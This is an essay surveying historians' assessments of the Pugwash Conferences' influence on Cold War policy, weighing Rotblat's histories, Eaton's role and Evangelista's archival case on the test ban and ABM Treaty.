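# Historians' assessments of the Pugwash Conferences' influence on the Cold War

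## What Pugwash was and why its influence is hard to measure

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (Pugwash) are private meetings at which scientists from rival states discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers of war. They began in 1957, during the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and continue today. The name also covers the leadership that runs the meetings and the national groups that support them. In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born physicist who was its secretary general until 1973. Historians broadly agree on how the meetings came about, but they dispute whether private talk among scientists changed anything Cold War governments did. Some doubt that the surviving evidence can settle the matter.

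Assessments of Pugwash's influence differ widely. Holden Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarising a survey of the scholarship for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that Pugwash had "a strong claim" to having influenced national and international politics. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Dialogue Across Divides*, call its impact on world politics "modest", but also credit it with helping to prepare the ground for at least six arms control treaties. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), disputed a view he found common among observers, that activists like those in Pugwash had a negligible effect and that the Reagan administration alone ended the Cold War. Bernd Kubbig (1998) took a middle position, concluding from his sources that Pugwash mattered as a forum for communication but had limits.

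### From the manifesto to the first conference

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected. Radioactive fallout showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) traces the origins of Pugwash to the alarm that followed, when scientists publicly challenged official assurances that fallout posed little danger to health.

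The British philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before his death in April 1955, and nine other eminent figures, most of them Nobel laureates, also signed. Russell read the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Rotblat, who chaired the event, places it at Caxton Hall in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001). Some later scholarship places it at the Guildhall, which seems to be a mistake. The manifesto asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and asked scientists to meet and discuss how to avert the danger.

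Arranging that meeting took two years. Russell and his colleagues sent out invitations for New Delhi in December 1956, but Russell cancelled because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The conference took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for it. By the usual count, 22 scientists came from ten countries, including some from each Cold War bloc and some from neither. Rotblat recalled that the organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants broadly agreed and decided to continue.

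According to Kraft and colleagues, participants at the first Pugwash meeting set three aims: to influence governments, to give scientists a channel of communication, and to educate the public. Influence on policy is therefore one of the standards the founders set for themselves.

### How Pugwash worked

The participants left the organising to a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. The committee first met in London in December 1957 and spent two days arguing about what kind of meeting to hold. Rabinowitch wanted gatherings where scientists could clarify their thinking about the social effects of science. The physicist Leo Szilard, who attended though he was not a member, wanted smaller meetings on immediate political problems,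 aimed at governments. The committee agreed to alternate between the two. According to Rotblat, the broader type eventually became the annual conference, and the political type became a series of small workshops, up to ten a year.

*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) gives the fullest description of how Pugwash worked. Nobody could join; the Continuing Committee chose whom to invite, often on a word-of-mouth recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another the next. Those who had attended at least one conference called themselves Pugwashites. In principle, participants represented only themselves, although communist governments selected and briefed the scientists they let travel. Participants were not supposed to attribute remarks to their speakers outside the meetings.

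Conferences lasted three to five days. Participants read the papers beforehand and argued over them in plenary sessions, and the organisers set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations. Participants could also talk at banquets and concerts and on walks. At the end, the conference issued a public statement of its findings and recommendations, which went to politicians and the press without identifying who had argued for what.

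From 1958 the Continuing Committee also encouraged scientists to form national groups, which raised money, held their own discussions and reported to the committee each year. There were ten groups by 1962 and about thirty a decade later. Attendance also grew. The London conference of 1962 drew 175 people, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had been to at least one conference. The twentieth-anniversary conference in Munich in 1977 had 223 participants from 47 countries.

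In the early years, officials in Washington and London were suspicious of Pugwash, and some critics thought it was a front organisation, a body that appears independent but serves a government or party. Around 1960 those governments began to see it as useful, and people with access to those in power began to attend, including Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner from the United States and Solly Zuckerman from Britain. Pugwash became an early example of Track II diplomacy, unofficial talks between people from rival states who do not formally represent their governments. (Some writers use the term Track 1.5 when serving officials take part.) Participants in such talks can try out ideas without committing anyone to them, but because the talks are unofficial, governments need not leave any record of having listened.

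### The treaties in question

Most claims for Pugwash's influence concern two agreements. The Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for defence against ballistic missiles. The two governments cut the limit to one site each in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

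Some people who feared nuclear war wanted to limit missile defences because they could undermine deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by keeping the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would lose its power to retaliate and would probably build more missiles to regain it. In a crisis, both sides would also have a motive to strike first, since a defence works better against a damaged enemy's weakened retaliation than against a full attack. American scientists brought this argument to their Soviet colleagues in the 1960s, and whether it reached the Kremlin through them is the most studied question about Pugwash's influence.

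### What a historian has to show

To say that Pugwash influenced a government is to assert a chain of events:

1. Someone puts an idea forward at a meeting.
2. A participant who did not already hold the idea accepts it.
3. That participant carries it home and gets it to a person who makes decisions.
4. The government then adopts a policy different from the one it would otherwise have adopted.

Each step requires a different kind of evidence. Conference papers and statements can often establish the first, though the idea need not have originated at the conference. In a case study of Pugwash and the ABM Treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rani found that the Americans arrived with their argument already formed and spent their effort on persuasion. The second step requires some record of what a person thought before and after, and a delegate who has to answer to his government may not say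 so if he changes his mind. The third requires evidence of what an adviser and a minister said to each other.

No archive can hold direct proof of the fourth step, because it concerns something that did not happen. Leaders may sign a treaty because they want better relations, or because the weapon they are giving up does not work. They may also hear the scientists' argument from somebody else, such as the other side's diplomats. Unofficial talks also tend to flourish when governments are already looking for an accommodation, so the same political change may lead to both talks and treaties without the talks causing the treaties.

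Doubt also accumulates along the chain. A historian who is 70 per cent sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 24 per cent sure of the whole. That figure is somewhat too low, since several people can carry the same idea home and only one of them has to succeed. But it helps explain how scholars can accept most of the same facts and still disagree widely about Pugwash's influence.

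They may also be making claims of different strength. A doctoral student of arms control, commenting on Rani's study, asked whether the argument was that the discussions had been necessary for the treaty or only that they had helped. Much writing on Pugwash leaves this unclear. The phrase "laid the groundwork for" can mean either, and evidence that Pugwash helped falls well short of showing that it was necessary.

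### Direct and indirect influence

Most recent work on Pugwash adopts a distinction made by the historian James Voorhees. In a 2002 book on the Dartmouth Conference, another series of unofficial US-Soviet meetings, he separated direct influence on a particular government decision from indirect influence on "the climate of opinion in which policy is made". Kraft and colleagues judge that Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may also have had direct influence. Two years after that assessment, Kraft and Sachse were more guarded. They still thought indirect influence more likely, given how Pugwash operated, but considered both kinds difficult to document.

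Claims of indirect influence are easier to believe than claims of direct influence, but harder to test. They don't have to identify a particular scientist in a particular office, but they still require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and a climate of opinion has many causes, including newspapers, protest marches and the Cuban missile crisis. Kraft and Sachse also ask whether influence includes a friendship made at a conference, or an off-the-record remark that someone passes to a third person and that later comes up in a discussion among senior officials. If such things always count, it is hard to see how any international meeting could lack influence, and the word no longer distinguishes Pugwash from an ordinary physics congress.

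### Why the record is thin

The habits that made Pugwash attractive to its participants are a large part of why historians struggle to measure its influence. The leaders knew that intelligence services were interested in their meetings, and they were wary of writing down anything sensitive. They did business in person and by telephone, including in quiet conversations at scientific meetings or on planes. Kraft and Sachse describe the Continuing Committee's minutes as typically a list of agenda points, perhaps with a brief note of what the members decided to do. Because of the rule against attribution, the records also leave out who persuaded whom, which historians need to know to establish the second step of the chain.

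On the government side, the obstacle is secrecy, since many records of nuclear policy remain classified in both Western and Russian archives. Rani notes that very little evidence survives of any advice Soviet leaders received on arms control, and infers that the lack of documents showing scientists lobbying them should not count heavily against the idea that scientists did so. The inference is sound, but the lack of documents does not support the idea either, because it is compatible with scientists having had a great deal of influence or none.

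The surviving records are scattered across national archives, so anyone tracing an idea from an American laboratory through a conference to Moscow must work in several collections and several languages. The purpose of some of the best documents also limits their value as evidence. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, single out a 1972 report on fifteen years of Pugwash as particularly valuable. Evangelista found it in the archive of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, wrote it to justify continued government support, so it is good evidence of what he thought his superiors would value but weaker evidence of what Pugwash had achieved.

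Participants' memories fill some of the gaps. Christiansen and Simonen began their book because so much of the history was unrecorded and the participants were ageing. They report, for instance, that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said four or five of the main architects of his reforms had attended Pugwash meetings. They heard this second-hand in 2024, after Gorbachev's death. It may well be accurate, but it doesn't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind, and people who gave years to Pugwash have reason to remember it as important.

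Three bodies of work have used this material most fully. Rotblat's histories, which he began publishing in the 1960s, recount the meetings from the inside and gave later writers their basic narrative. Evangelista used Moscow archives and interviews to argue in *Unarmed Forces* that Pugwash affected Soviet arms control policy. Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse edited two collections of national case studies, a 2018 journal issue (with Holger Nehring) and a 2020 book. These studies examine what scientists and governments in each country wanted from Pugwash, as well as whether it changed policy.

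## Rotblat's histories and what they left out

Joseph Rotblat helped to found Pugwash, ran it as secretary from 1957 and as secretary general from 1959 to 1973, and wrote its first histories. Kraft and colleagues point out that the post of secretary general gave him the only permanent seat on the Continuing Committee. For decades, anyone who wanted to know what Pugwash had done had to start with his books. Lodovica Clavarino, a reviewer in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, remarks that Rotblat wrote many of the works on the subject.

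### The story Rotblat told

Rotblat published his first book, *Science and World Affairs*, in 1962, five years after Pugwash began. *Pugwash: The First Ten Years* followed in 1967, and *Scientists in the Quest for Peace*, which documents twenty-one conferences, in 1972. The books are partly reference works that record who attended the conferences, what they discussed and what statements they issued. Kraft and Sachse refer readers to the 1967 history for full lists of participants.

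Rotblat set these records within a story in which scientists are the main actors. The 1962 book begins with the British and American scientists who formed associations after the war to campaign for control of the atomic bomb. The hydrogen bomb revives their campaign, and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto leads directly to the first conference. Rotblat told much the same story in a 2001 article in *Physics Today*, but said more about his own part. He wrote that he and Rabinowitch had begun planning a meeting with Soviet scientists after Stalin's death in 1953, and that the first conference used the agenda they had drawn up by 1955. He credited Russell with starting the movement. He thought the participants agreed as well as they did largely because they were scientists. About 70 per cent were physicists, who knew one another's work and trusted one another's integrity.

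His claims about policy in the article are modest. The only nuclear treaty he named was the Test Ban Treaty, and he did not write that Pugwash brought it about. He wrote that Pugwash worked mainly to avert nuclear war and halt the arms race, and that this required limited treaties, which acted as brakes. His firmest claim was that Pugwash gave scientists from both sides somewhere to talk, even when the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan interrupted official relations. He also called the leading Soviet participants influential with their government, but gave no example of a decision they had changed.

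The organisation has made bolder claims. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1980) recalled that on issues such as the test ban and missile defence it had concentrated on "directly influencing decisions at the highest possible political level". Strictly, this is only a claim to have tried. In *Learning to think in new ways*, a page on its website, British Pugwash says that Pugwash under Rotblat contributed to the Test Ban Treaty and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

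### The case for believing the participants

Rotblat was one of the few sources who took part in the meetings. In *Fifty Pugwash Conferences*, Rotblat (2000) counted about 260 meetings since 1957, more than 80 per cent of them symposia, workshops and study groups. The early conferences produced long official proceedings, but participants' memories are often the only evidence of what people told one another outside the sessions.

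One of Rotblat's stories shows what a historian would lose by ignoring them. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet group, formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates to a disarmament congress the Soviet government was planning in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the idea because he thought the congress was a propaganda exercise that would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. Afterwards, he recalled, Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it. If Rotblat remembered correctly, Topchiev was relieved by the refusal, but minutes of the meeting could show only that he made his government's request and the committee turned it down. Rotblat is the only witness and comes out of the story well, so it is weak evidence on its own. But such exchanges would have happened if Pugwash worked as its members said it did, and official documents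 would not have recorded them.

Rotblat reported setbacks as well as successes. In the 1967 history he judged the 1959 conference at Baden, in Austria, less effective than earlier ones and described very heated sessions on the test ban. He also reported that a questionnaire Pugwash sent to 35,000 scientists had a response rate of 83 per cent in the Soviet Union but only 20 per cent in Western countries, an awkward result for a body that Western critics accused of serving Moscow.

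People outside Pugwash also praised it. The Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the 1995 Peace Prize to Rotblat and Pugwash "for their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms". From the 1960s, heads of state sent messages of support to the annual conferences. Kraft and colleagues treat these messages, the prize and later acknowledgements by Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev as signs that Pugwash mattered politically. Kraft and Sachse also list Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor from 1974 to 1982, among those who acknowledged Pugwash.

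A statesman's testimony is better than a scientist's in one respect, because he can say whether the advice reached him. Kissinger is a weaker witness than Schmidt on this point, since he had attended Pugwash meetings himself. But general praise does not show that Pugwash altered any particular decision, and a message of greeting takes a government almost no effort. The Nobel citation is for efforts, so even someone who thought the efforts had failed could endorse it. Together, the tributes are good evidence that senior people considered Pugwash useful and respectable, but weak evidence of direct influence.

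### Eaton's conferences and the "true history"

The most searching criticism of Rotblat's account concerns Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who paid for the first conference. In *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, Zaidi (2023) compared Eaton's personal papers in Cleveland with Rotblat's in Cambridge. He concluded that the leaders of Pugwash wrote an official history partly to separate themselves from Eaton.

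In December 1954, before Russell had written his manifesto, Eaton announced that he would turn his house in Pugwash into a "Thinkers' Lodge", where intellectuals from around the world could discuss the problems of the day. The biologist Julian Huxley came to the first gathering in August 1955. A year later Eaton brought together guests from China, the Soviet Union, Israel, Iraq and several Western countries to discuss the Middle East. After the guests had quarrelled for three days, he cancelled the next day's sessions and took everybody out in a boat.

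These meetings already had much of what people later admired in the scientists' conferences. Guests talked in private and spoke for themselves rather than for institutions. They brought their spouses, played croquet and sometimes ate in a converted lobster-packing shed by the water. Russell later said he had accepted Eaton's offer partly because Eaton had experience with similar conferences, but in his 1962 history Rotblat denied any connection with the Thinkers' Lodge meetings and presented Eaton as one of several possible funders. Zaidi argues persuasively that Eaton supplied the setting and style of the first conference. However, its subject and agenda did not come from Eaton, and Rotblat's account of their origins still holds.

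Eaton's politics caused the trouble. He called for friendship with the Soviet Union, compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television, and in September 1959 urged the committee to endorse Khrushchev's proposal for universal disarmament. He also spoke of the scientists' meetings as if they were his own. In May 1960 Edith Russell, Bertrand Russell's wife, complained to Rotblat that the latest conference proceedings, prepared by Eaton's office, called Eaton the "founder of the Pugwash movement". She wanted a statement of the facts sent to all participants. News that Eaton would receive the Lenin Peace Prize came the same month.

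The Continuing Committee discussed the matter in London in June. It was concerned about money as well as reputation. The Ford Foundation had recently refused a grant, partly because it found Pugwash too political and partly because it assumed Eaton was already paying. The members decided to correct the impression that Eaton was the founder by "writing a true history of Pugwash". Rotblat's papers contain a manuscript history that Kraft and colleagues date to about 1961, and the book appeared the following year. This sequence closely fits Zaidi's reading.

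Dmitri Skobeltsyn, one of the Soviet members, told his colleagues at the time that if Eaton distorted the truth about Pugwash, so did they, by presenting the meetings as conferences of scientists when this was not always strictly true. The committee was right on the main point, that Eaton had not founded Pugwash, but in correcting that claim the "true history" made his part look smaller than it was. Zaidi could reconstruct the affair partly because Rotblat kept both the minutes and Edith Russell's letter.

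### The twenty-third participant

In his histories, Rotblat puts attendance at the first conference at 22, while Zaidi puts it at 23. The difference is Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist whom Rotblat and Russell agreed not to count as an official participant. Zaidi takes this finding from a chapter by the historian Geoffrey Roberts, and says they left Burhop out of the count to make the meeting look closer to the political centre.

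The count of 22 can be checked against the caption to a group photograph in Rotblat's own article, which names 25 people, 21 in the picture and four absent. Leaving out Eaton, the host, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet group's interpreter, gives 23. To reach 22, one also has to leave out Burhop, who appears in the picture.

Kraft and colleagues list Burhop among those who organised the conference from London, with Russell, Powell, Rotblat and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Burhop was also a senior figure in the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a Communist-led body that Russell was anxious to keep separate from the conference. Powell held a senior position there too, yet he appears in the count, so the organisers reduced the visible presence of the left without removing it. They were also flexible about who counted as a scientist, since the 22 include David Cavers,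 a Harvard law professor.

The discrepancy of one name matters because the number has been copied so often, though it makes no difference to what the meeting achieved. British Pugwash (2025) still gives 22 scientists in a booklet on its history, as do several academic historians who have worked in Rotblat's archive. When many books agree on a detail about early Pugwash, they may all be repeating Rotblat.

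### The break with Eaton

Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* (2020) explains why the Americans in particular wanted to be rid of Eaton. In September 1960 a news agency quoted him saying that the next session of "his" conference would take place in Moscow. The three American members of the Continuing Committee, Eugene Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied in a public letter that Eaton had neither initiated the conferences nor decided their content, and that in future he could attend only as a guest. Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, one of the journals that printed the letter, so Sachse describes it as in effect "a letter to himself".

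The timing had to do with the presidential election. American scientists feared attacks at home if they went to Moscow during the campaign, and several withdrew. Jerome Wiesner, who was likely to become science adviser if Kennedy won, told the committee that the Americans had worked for two years to gain their government's support and now seemed close to getting it. They did not want Eaton to spoil it. Their fear of guilt by association was reasonable, since a hostile US Senate report discussed Eaton at length the following year.

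Sachse concludes that there would have been no Pugwash conferences without Eaton. That may be too strong, since the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had also offered to pay if the scientists met in Monte Carlo. But Eaton provided staff as well as money. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff ran the conference office, and at the second conference she and the radiobiologist Patricia Lindop processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and proceedings. Royon's office also sent the questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. The committee took her duties away in 1960. Pugwash's official list of people at its meetings from 1957 to 2007 includes some important staff, but not Royon.

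Sachse's footnotes show smaller gaps in the 1967 history. Rotblat mentioned Eaton as a guest at the 1958 conference in Austria and acknowledged his support, but left out the speech Eaton gave at the close in Vienna. Sachse's source for the speech is an East German delegate's report to his party. Rotblat also attributed the first postponement of the Moscow conference to an inconvenient date for the Americans and too little time to prepare, but according to the committee's notes, it could not find enough suitable Americans, meaning people "favourable to Pugwash ideas and well in with government as well".

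With that last omission, Rotblat smoothed over the politics and left out some of the better evidence for Pugwash's influence. The notes show that the committee deliberately sought people who could carry ideas to those in power, which is the third step in the chain that a historian has to establish.

### What the books can and cannot establish

The leaders of Pugwash shaped the story of its origins for a political reason: they wanted it to look like the work of independent, moderate scientists, because American officials and foundations would deal with such people but not with friends of Khrushchev. Claims about Pugwash's part in the treaties could still be true, because they depend on other evidence and concern what advisers and governments did in 1963 and 1972, after Eaton had lost his influence over the conferences.

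Sachse accepts one of them. She writes that contacts between Kennedy's advisers, such as Wiesner, and their Soviet counterparts, such as the geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov, helped sustain the effort to stop nuclear tests and contributed to the Test Ban Treaty. So a historian can document Rotblat's omissions and still believe that Pugwash had an effect. However, she cites Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* for this point, so her agreement is not independent confirmation.

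The criticism is still a reason to read Rotblat's histories more carefully, since a historian who adjusted the reported attendance to suit an audience might also adjust a claim of success. He might have exaggerated Pugwash's influence because it was his life's work, or understated it because the organization depended on discretion and would probably have lost a minister's cooperation by boasting that it had steered him.

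Rotblat's books remain very good evidence of who attended, what was on the agenda and what the participants agreed to say in public. Nobody was better placed to record these things, though "participant" was sometimes a political category. The books also show how the founders wanted their intentions to be seen, but letters are better evidence of what they privately intended. In May 1959, for example, Rabinowitch told Rotblat that providing an indirect channel between governments required the trust of the "establishments", and he suggested that the private meetings could do without some of Pugwash's more outspoken members.

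Pugwash's effect on governments is harder to establish from Rotblat's records. In July 1957 the first conference called for a suspension of nuclear tests, and a partial ban followed six years later. The records show that the conference made this call, but many other people were making it too. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests unilaterally in March 1958, and official negotiations on a ban began in Geneva that summer. Sachse notes at least one rival unofficial channel, the American editor Norman Cousins, who discussed the subject with Khrushchev in the early 1960s. To separate Pugwash's effect from these other influences, a historian needs to know what Khrushchev and Kennedy heard, from whom and when, and Rotblat was in no position to know that.

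## Evangelista's case that Pugwash changed Soviet policy

In the 1990s, after Russian archives had partly opened, Evangelista went to Moscow to find out what Soviet leaders had heard from scientists. In the forum with his colleagues, he recalls working in the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He also interviewed scientists and policymakers from both sides. In *Unarmed Forces*, he concludes that transnational actors, people or groups outside government who work across national borders, sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet security policy. He argues that they brought information and ideas into a closed society, which made moderate policies more likely than hard-line ones. Pugwash is one of several such groups in the book.

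The book won two scholarly prizes, listed in Evangelista's curriculum vitae (2017), and historians of Pugwash still start from it. Kraft and colleagues call it the seminal work on the subject and the only in-depth study to place the Soviet group in international politics. Part of its standing therefore comes from the lack of comparable studies. Evangelista wrote in 2019 that newer research on the Soviet side gave a much richer account than he had been able to give.

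*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, the sociologist Metta Spencer's notes on a conversation in March 1994, records Evangelista saying that the archives held less than one might hope. His case therefore relies a good deal on interviews, including those with the biochemist Paul Doty and the engineer Jack Ruina. Both were among the Americans who tried to change Soviet minds about missile defence, so they were hardly neutral judges of whether they succeeded.

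### Comparing leaders and issues

Evangelista followed three issues (nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces) from Khrushchev through Brezhnev and Gorbachev to the first years of Boris Yeltsin. He tried to avoid studying only successful treaties, because a historian can easily find scientists who had favoured them. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), an article he wrote while preparing the book, he explains that his cases vary in three ways: whether transnational actors were at work, whether political conditions gave them an opening, and whether Soviet policy became more moderate. If moderation tends to follow when both the actors and the opening are present, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation.

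This is a better design than a single case study, but three issues under four leaders give at most a dozen cases, and the leaders differed in many ways besides their contact with scientists. Gorbachev, for example, wanted reform in almost every area of policy. The comparison can make influence more plausible, but the argument still depends mostly on evidence about particular decisions.

### The paradox of state strength

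Evangelista argues that the concentration of power in the Soviet Union kept most outside ideas out of defence policy but helped any that the leaders adopted. He calls this the paradox of state strength. A few men made the decisions in secret, and outsiders such as foreign scientists had no free press or independent legislature through which to press a case. But once the leaders had adopted an idea, few people could stop them from carrying it out.

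In his lecture slides *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Evangelista lists respect for scientists as a source of privileged access to Soviet leaders. American scientists, by contrast, had to compete with many other groups for their government's attention.

The theory also predicts that when the Communist Party lost its monopoly of power around 1989, activists would find it easier to promote their ideas but harder to get them adopted. According to the 1995 article, which examines nuclear testing and missile defence, this happened. The same people kept pressing similar policies, but Gorbachev now faced rival pressures and could no longer simply impose his decisions.

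The prediction counts in the theory's favour, but so much else changed after 1989 that the effect of political structure is hard to isolate. For the earlier period, the theory answers the objection that a dictatorship would have ignored its scientists. It explains how Pugwash could have influenced Soviet policy but does not establish whether it did in a given case.

### The argument over missile defence

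Missile defence is the most detailed test of Evangelista's case. Timerbaev (2023), a Soviet diplomat who worked on arms control, recalls in *On Libya Antimissile defense* that the Soviet Union first intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961, well before the United States, and then began building a defensive system around Moscow. He describes the leadership's position, that defence was good and offence was evil, as naively simple.

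American scientists made the opposite case to their Soviet colleagues in 1964, including at that year's Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The physicist von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that they argued missile defences would fail against a determined attacker and feed the arms race, and that they proposed a treaty to limit them.

Evangelista points out that the Soviet scientists did not at first accept the premise that each side should keep the ability to devastate the other. Rani's case study, which draws mostly on *Unarmed Forces*, finds strong evidence that at least one important participant, the head of the Soviet delegation, changed his mind. He was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after thought those meetings were the reason. This is rare evidence for the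 second step in the chain of influence, a participant accepting a new idea, though it comes from the side that was trying to persuade him.

Von Hippel says that Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, then helped to persuade the Soviet government. He does not say what they told anyone in power, or when, and hardly any record of such advice survives.

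### Three days in Moscow

One surviving document, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, records the argument as it took place. It is an American record of a confidential meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. The Soviet Pugwash group hosted this meeting of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, a smaller offshoot of Pugwash for the two superpowers. Millionshchikov and Doty co-chaired the meeting.

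Six months earlier, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had publicly opposed limits on missile defence. Yet Millionshchikov's agenda for the scientists included ways of reducing defensive systems and "keeping them thin". Ruina applied the theory of the arms race to the Soviet Union's own missile defence programme. He told the Soviet side that it had helped bring about the American decision to build one, since American opponents of missile defence found it hard to argue for restraint while Moscow went ahead. The Soviet programme had also encouraged the Americans to develop missiles with several warheads, which could overwhelm a defence.

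Not everybody accepted it. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and general who was deputy chief of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, asked whether the Americans were saying that missile defence had led to the development of missiles with multiple warheads, and said that if so, he disagreed.

The Americans also changed their position, according to the record. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, said he was pleased to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which they had not done at Udaipur. He said Soviet proposals had always linked the two. Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser, replied that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess missile defence, and he now agreed that offensive and defensive weapons should be considered together. In 1972 the governments signed the ABM Treaty alongside an interim agreement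 on offensive missiles. If the scientists' meetings shaped those agreements, the Soviets and Americans probably influenced each other.

The meeting provides unusually good evidence that the argument reached people close to power. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies the observers who sat at the back without speaking. They included a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff who dealt with disarmament, a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel. Some attended only part of the time, but their presence means the case no longer depends on guessing what a scientist might have told an official privately. The record can't show whether they agreed with what they heard.

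Doty's opening remarks make it harder to argue that Pugwash steadily persuaded the Soviet side. He regretted that the two sides had not kept in very close contact over the previous three years, and worried that they had come to see the strategic balance differently. During those years, Soviet diplomats had been working on the problem themselves.

### The file at the Foreign Ministry

According to Timerbaev, on 16 January 1964, the month the Udaipur conference opened, the director of the US arms control agency, William Foster, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, raised with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the idea of giving up missile defences. Timerbaev says that similar appeals reached a deputy foreign minister and some well-known Soviet scholars who took part in Pugwash, and that his superior, Kirill Novikov, told him to collect all the appeals.

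By late 1965 or early 1966 the file held enough material to use, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, signed a note asking the party leadership to order a study of the question. What Timerbaev called a "brouhaha" followed. Shchukin, who would question the Americans in 1967, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to explore informally whether an agreement covering both defensive and offensive weapons was possible. Foster was unenthusiastic about such an agreement.

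Timerbaev's memoir supports Evangelista's argument only in part. It confirms that officials used reports from Pugwash participants, among other material, to put the issue before the party leadership, and few sources trace the third step of the chain so concretely. But the same file also held approaches from the American government, and Novikov had his own reasons. He thought that an effective defence was virtually impossible to build and that trying would provoke the Americans into adding missiles. The second idea is almost exactly the American scientists' argument, but Timerbaev does not say where Novikov got it.

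If Moscow was privately exploring limits in March 1966, Kosygin's performance at Glassboro was a poor guide to what his government would accept, and the shift between 1967 and 1972 was smaller than it looked from outside. Timerbaev was writing some forty years later about his own ministry's foresight, so his account needs the same caution as the scientists'. The episode also qualifies the paradox of state strength, because officials in the centralised Soviet state still fought over policy.

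### Would the leaders have agreed anyway?

In mid-1968 the two governments agreed to open talks, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until late 1969. According to the Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021), the sides agreed only in May 1971 to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defences. They signed it a year later. Historians disagree about why the Soviet leaders wanted it.

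The simplest explanation for the treaty is that Soviet leaders expected missile defence to cost billions of roubles and fail, so they gave up little by signing. They also wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with Washington. Evangelista argues that none of these motives was decisive, because some optimism about the technology survived. Rani thinks his account and the simpler one are about equally likely. Shchukin's resistance supports Evangelista, since he was close to the programme and still believed in it, but Novikov's pessimism supports the simpler explanation.

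A government that merely thinks a weapon is useless can stop building it without a treaty. A treaty also restrains the other side, and by December 1967 the United States had decided to deploy its own missile defence. Soviet leaders who doubted their own system could still fear a better American one, and would have been glad to give up theirs if the Americans did the same. This explanation does not depend on scientists' influence or a theory of strategic stability. It fits the years from 1968 to 1972 well, but the soundings of March 1966 less well, because Washington had not yet decided to deploy anything.

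Evangelista also points out that Soviet officials came to use the scientists' reasoning, in public and in private talks with Americans. Rani replies that they may have adopted the Americans' vocabulary to show that they were ready to negotiate, or learned the argument from American officials. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because the State Department's official history of the period describes President Johnson pressing the Kremlin for a strategic arms agreement in his last two years in office.

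The evidence best supports the view that Pugwash contributed to the change in Soviet policy. Scientists gave some well-placed Soviet colleagues a reason to accept limits, and their reports helped the Foreign Ministry raise the question. It is much harder to argue that the leaders would have refused the treaty without this influence.

### An American idea and its carriers

The political scientist Emanuel Adler had already traced the idea from the American side. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) attributes the ABM Treaty to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share policy-relevant knowledge, values, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy they want adopted. These experts were American strategists and scientists who worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. The American government accepted their ideas, which also spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in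 the treaty.

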